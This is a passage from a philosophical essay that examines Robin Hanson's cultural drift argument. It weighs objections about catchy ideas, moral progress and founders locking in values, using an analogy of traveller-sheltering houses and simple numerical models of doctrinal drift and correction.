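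A stronger objection, which Hanson considers in *I Fear Maladaptive Culture*, is that norms may change for good reasons. He writes that if people had first evolved a powerful ability to reason about whom to copy, rapid change in norms would mostly make sense, even when we couldn't follow the reasoning. But he reads the research on cultural evolution as showing that people copied first and later came to rely on reason only where they could judge results, as in fishing. On this view, basic norms are what people are least able to judge by reason.

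That reply makes it doubtful that norms in general change by reasoning, but it can't settle any particular case. People who changed their minds about slavery had arguments, and we can examine those arguments however the human brain evolved. The order in which abilities evolved is also a poor guide to what people can do with them now.

Ideas may also spread because they are catchy. A belief that leads people to spend their evenings persuading strangers instead of raising children could spread while the families who hold it dwindle. This selection among ideas, which resembles the selection among members within a single house, would explain a steady fall in fertility better than random drift does. It also fits Hanson's main premise, because villages that adopted such an idea in 1700 would have declined relative to their neighbours. If catchy ideas are the cause, a community could gain more by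 limiting its exposure to them than by waiting for rival cultures to appear.

We also don't know how adaptive people's values ever were. Sripada and Stich, in *Evolution, culture, and the irrationality of the emotions*, argue that emotions depend on a person's "value structure", a mentally represented set of goals, values and standards, and that these will often be maladaptive. If this is true of people in general, war and famine did less to keep values adaptive in 1700 than Hanson suggests, and less has been lost since.

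### Whose loss would it be?

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* examines from whose point of view cultural drift is a problem. If the Amish replace a liberal culture that has stopped having children, selection between cultures is working as it should, and humanity survives. But the harms Hanson mentions, such as less innovation and liberty, are harms by the standards of the disappearing culture. The essay suggests that he doesn't need the theory of cultural evolution to say that low fertility threatens things many of us value.

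Hanson confirmed in the comments that this is the idea. He said that Romans who loved their culture should have wanted to prevent Christians from replacing it, and that the purpose of looking from outside is to see such a threat. He is right that people inside a culture can overlook a danger to it, but he also concedes that calling a norm maladaptive is only a warning that it may disappear. Whether its disappearance would be a loss depends on whether the norm is worth keeping.

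Hanson's reasoning may also be circular, according to the sympathetic essay on his ideas. He argues that a culture is dying because it resists natural selection, yet he wants to save parts of it from natural selection. The circularity disappears if those parts can be separated from the rest. For example, someone who values free inquiry and doesn't mind large families could try to protect inquiry by changing the norms that lower fertility. But if free inquiry itself lowers fertility, the conflict is real, and judging values by whether they last can't resolve it. The essay suggests building monasteries to preserve what people value until conditions improve, which is an easier safeguard and has a long history.

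### Correcting the founders

A reader commenting on *Abstraction Worsens Drift* argues that if founders had locked in the values of 1500, they would have locked in slavery and the Inquisition. The reader adds that people from 1500 would be horrified to see women vote and own land. Our descendants in 2500 may look back on us as we look back on people from 1500, so the reader asks why we should want to stop them from changing.

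The examples are persuasive, but the approval of later generations is weak evidence of progress. A house that had come to enjoy turning travellers away would consider its founders naive. If values change at random from one generation to the next, and each generation judges others by how closely they agree with it, every generation will find its distant ancestors worse than its parents and conclude that morality has been improving.

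How the change happened would be better evidence. A change has more in its favour if it followed the discovery of a factual mistake, survived when the people it harmed could answer back, or applied a principle its opponents already accepted. The abolition of slavery does well on these tests, while a house that starts charging for beds because its neighbour has a better roof does badly.

Moral gains may also depend on circumstances. In *De-Moralization and the Evolution of Invalid Moral Norms* and the chapters before it, Buchanan and Powell develop a theory of moral progress that begins with inclusivity, the extension of moral concern to more people. They accept that some environments are hostile to inclusive commitments, and suggest that people living there may be less to blame for violating those commitments but may still have a duty to change the environment. On this view, nothing guarantees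 that later generations will be better. The view also counts against restoring selection by reviving war, poverty and disease. Hanson notes that this might help to make cultures adaptive again, at what he calls severe costs, and the loss of inclusive values could be one of them.

Unguided change does not tend to correct mistakes. Suppose founders have 100 moral provisions, and each has ten possible versions, only one of which is right. If every change picks a version at random, the doctrine will end up with about ten right provisions, however many it started with. Even founders who were right about only thirty would do better to forbid change. Hanson similarly guesses in the podcast interview that a thousand unchecked changes in values will be bad overall, though he has little confidence either way about any single change.

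Now suppose that members reason about the provisions, and in each generation correct 4 per cent of the wrong ones and introduce errors into 1 per cent of the right ones. The doctrine will move towards 80 right provisions out of 100. Founders who began with 60 should allow the change, since their successors will have 70 after about fourteen generations. Founders who began with 90 should forbid it, since their successors will have fewer.

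Founders don't know how many of their provisions are right, and the most confident founders are not necessarily the most reliable. Locking in an error may prevent anyone from correcting it, whereas successors can later rediscover something good that was lost because founders allowed too much change. That favours leaving some room for correction, unless drift would itself lead to a state nobody could leave.

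### Admitting reasons and excluding competition

The obvious compromise is to let members change doctrine because they are persuaded, but not because rivals are growing faster. Finnveden and colleagues considered a version of this when they thought a good institution might be open to change through votes or moral reflection but closed to other sources of change.

To apply this distinction, a community has to tell whether its members want a change because of pressure or argument, which is hard because members under pressure usually have arguments as well. The houses could remove the competitive advantage by agreeing that either all of them will charge for beds or none will. If members still want fees when no house can gain on another by charging, they probably want them for some other reason. But a rule that makes every house change together also creates the single culture that worries Hanson,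 in which one mistake affects everyone.

Trials would preserve more variety. Ten houses could charge travellers a fee for twenty years while all houses founded daughters at the same fixed rate, so that the fee couldn't spread through faster growth. The other houses would then look at what had happened to travellers and decide whether to charge too. In October 2026 Hanson was considering directed trials of culture, and he warned that civilisations may keep rising and falling unless people find ways to drive adaptation other than mass death and fragmentation. Trials have a weakness that follows from his first premise, because the norms that matter most may take several generations to show their effects, and someone has to choose in advance which effects count.

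Even if members exclude competition from the decision, past competition can also affect who makes it. If fees have already made the houses that charge them more numerous, most of the people who now reflect on fees will have grown up with them. The members could reduce this bias by giving each version of the doctrine the same number of votes, however many houses follow it, but people would then have a reason to invent new versions.

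Reflection can also move a community far from its founders through small steps. If each generation keeps 97 per cent of what its parents taught and revises the rest after careful argument, only about 22 per cent of the founders' teaching will remain after fifty generations. Whether this is a loss depends on what happened to the founders' central purposes. Founders who want to protect those purposes but still allow correction might state them in general terms, such as "shelter whoever is in danger from the cold", and let successors revise everything else. If Hanson is right about abstraction, however, successors will copy a general purpose less reliably than a rule about lamps. Founders could reduce this problem by recording difficult cases alongside the purpose, including some on which they disagreed.
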